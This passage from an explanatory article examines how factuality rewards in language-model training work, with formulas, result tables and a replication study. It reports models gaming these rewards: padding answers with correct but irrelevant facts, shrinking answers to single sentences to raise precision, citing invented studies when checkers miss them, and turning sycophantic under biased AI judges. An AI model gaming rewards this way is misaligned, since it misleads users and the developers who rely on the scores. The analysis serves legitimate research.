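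The reward model had only the text, so it couldn't distinguish honest reasoning from reasoning written to fit a known answer. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also telling the reward model whether the model's answer changed when they removed the solution. Better human judgment of the text alone would not have supplied that information.

### Rewards based on checked facts

Developers can avoid relying on raters' impressions by rewarding answers for passing a factual check. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with the claim-checking program VeriScore. They sped it up from two minutes per answer to under five seconds, fast enough to score answers while the model was training. Their reward is

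$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number with support. *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

Trained with a weight on relevance but none on detail, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average precision on six tests from 45.0 to 68.1 percent. Different versions of the reward gave these results:

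| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
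| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision produced answers that scored lowest with a separate judge, GPT-4o. It had learned to add correct but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few specifics about his work, and then listed facts about immigration law.

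The precision term explains why. Suppose the model can add one more claim, which has probability *p* of being right. Doing so raises the expected value of that term only if

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

The right-hand side is the answer's current precision score. The gist of the sample answer and its three true details would score 4/5, so another detail is worth adding only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. This sensibly discourages inventing a trial, but a claim that is certain to be right always raises the score, even if nobody asked for it.

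Even the version with relevance averaged almost 11 unsupported claims per answer, about half as many as before. Some of these may have been true, but the program found no evidence for them.

Chen and colleagues also turned the checks into preference data. They had the model write ten answers to each question, picked two of similar length but very different precision, and trained the model to prefer the more accurate one. Precision rose to 67.8 percent, nearly as high as with the direct reward, but the trained model won only 37.8 percent of comparisons with the original. Preference data can teach accuracy if someone checks the facts first, but they may also teach the model to neglect other qualities of a good answer.

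### All or nothing

When a reward averages scores across an answer's claims, an answer that cites an invented study can still score well if its other claims are correct. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this by giving 1 to an answer with no errors and 0 to any other. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a binary reward of this kind, based on retrieved evidence.

The drawback is that adding any uncertain detail lowers the expected reward. Adding one detail with a 95 percent chance of being right to a correct answer lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.95, and adding 12 such details lowers it to 0.54. Leaving them all out maximizes the expected reward, even though nearly every one would have been true.

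Models do learn this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with several rewards. For each training question, they also had language models list the key points that a good answer should cover. The table shows the results on factual tests, with coverage of the key points scored from 0 to 1:

| What the reward counted | Answers without errors | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
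|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| No errors | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| No errors, detail, general preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| No errors, key points, general preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Key points | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Rewarding a model only for error-free answers nearly doubled the share of answers without errors, but it also made answers shorter and less complete. A second model's answers shrank even more, from 19.4 claims per answer to 8.6. Rewarding only the key points had the opposite effect, and fewer than one answer in ten was free of errors.

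Wang and colleagues prefer the mixed reward in the fourth row, which gives half its weight to having no errors, 40 percent to the key points and 10 percent to general preference. It improved both accuracy and coverage, but nearly three quarters of the answers still contained an error. One reason may be that an answer loses all the points for being error-free with its first invented detail. Adding a second lowers the reward no further, and the longer answer may cover more key points.

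None of the rewards helped much when models had to write biographies from memory. The share of error-free answers stayed near zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' lack of knowledge about the people. The models could still have learned to write shorter biographies with only the facts they knew. With an all-or-nothing reward, though, a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no signal about which changes help.

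### Do these rewards make models more accurate?

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five published training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter model, none substantially improved its performance on a common set of tests.

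The rewards often favoured something other than accuracy. One method, built for short questions, taught the model to answer almost everything in a single word or sentence. The model's biographies then averaged 0.4 supported claims, down from 12 before training, yet their precision was the highest of all. Another method made answers longer and lowered their precision.

With Chen's reward, 36 percent of biographies contained claims that were correct but irrelevant to the question. Such claims were about as common with every method that produced long answers, so the reward didn't create the habit of including them. But the reward did rise with the number of irrelevant claims, and its relevance term was too weak to offset this.

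These results don't refute the original ones. Amatya and colleagues gave Chen's method a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters, so they may have stopped before most of the improvement occurred. They trained each method only once. Their findings are better evidence about what the rewards favour than about how much accuracy full training could bring.

To test the checker, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, the checker was correct for 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A model trained on its verdicts would therefore lose reward for many details that are true but hard to confirm. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, measured precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote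 long answers. The answers were the same, so changing the evidence source would change what the model learns.

### Do missed details in preference data still matter?

There is a good case that these ratings matter less than they once did. Human preference has long been only one of several training signals. The reward model for Claude 2 combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness, and developers now also use automatic checks, especially in mathematics and programming. Factual error rates also appear to have fallen, judging by OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra. If raters' failure to catch wrong details dominated training, we would expect error rates to have risen.

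Falling error rates also weaken this mechanism. When a model rarely invents details, training has fewer invented details to reinforce, and rewarding detail mostly encourages useful information.

However, adding signals doesn't automatically push a model towards factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had precision 10 and 13 percentage points lower than comparable models without such reasoning. They suspect that training focused on mathematics and code had neglected facts. AI judges can also introduce biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to favour sycophancy. This model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down those values.

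How much a factual check helps depends on its weight. Suppose citing a study adds *g* to the reward from preferences, and the developer subtracts *w* when a checker finds that the study is invented. If the checker catches a share *c* of inventions and never rejects a real study, a model that is right with probability *p* gains from citing one when

$$p > 1 - \frac{g}{c\,w}$$

A detail that raises an answer's win rate to 60 percent adds about 0.4 to its reward. If a checker catches every invented study and the penalty for each is 0.5, the model gains on average by citing any study with more than a 20 percent chance of being real. With a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If the checker then catches only half of the inventions, the threshold falls to 60 percent.

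Developers of the leading models don't seem to publish these weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from factual checks and how much from better knowledge or web search. Fabricated details that raters miss are probably a minor problem now on well-documented subjects, where a checker can find a contradiction and a strong model rarely needs to guess.

Invented studies remain a harder case. If the developer ignores claims without evidence, *c* is close to zero for a study like Marlow and Teague's, and no realistic penalty will deter the model from citing it. If the developer counts missing evidence as an error, the model will learn to leave out obscure studies, including real ones.
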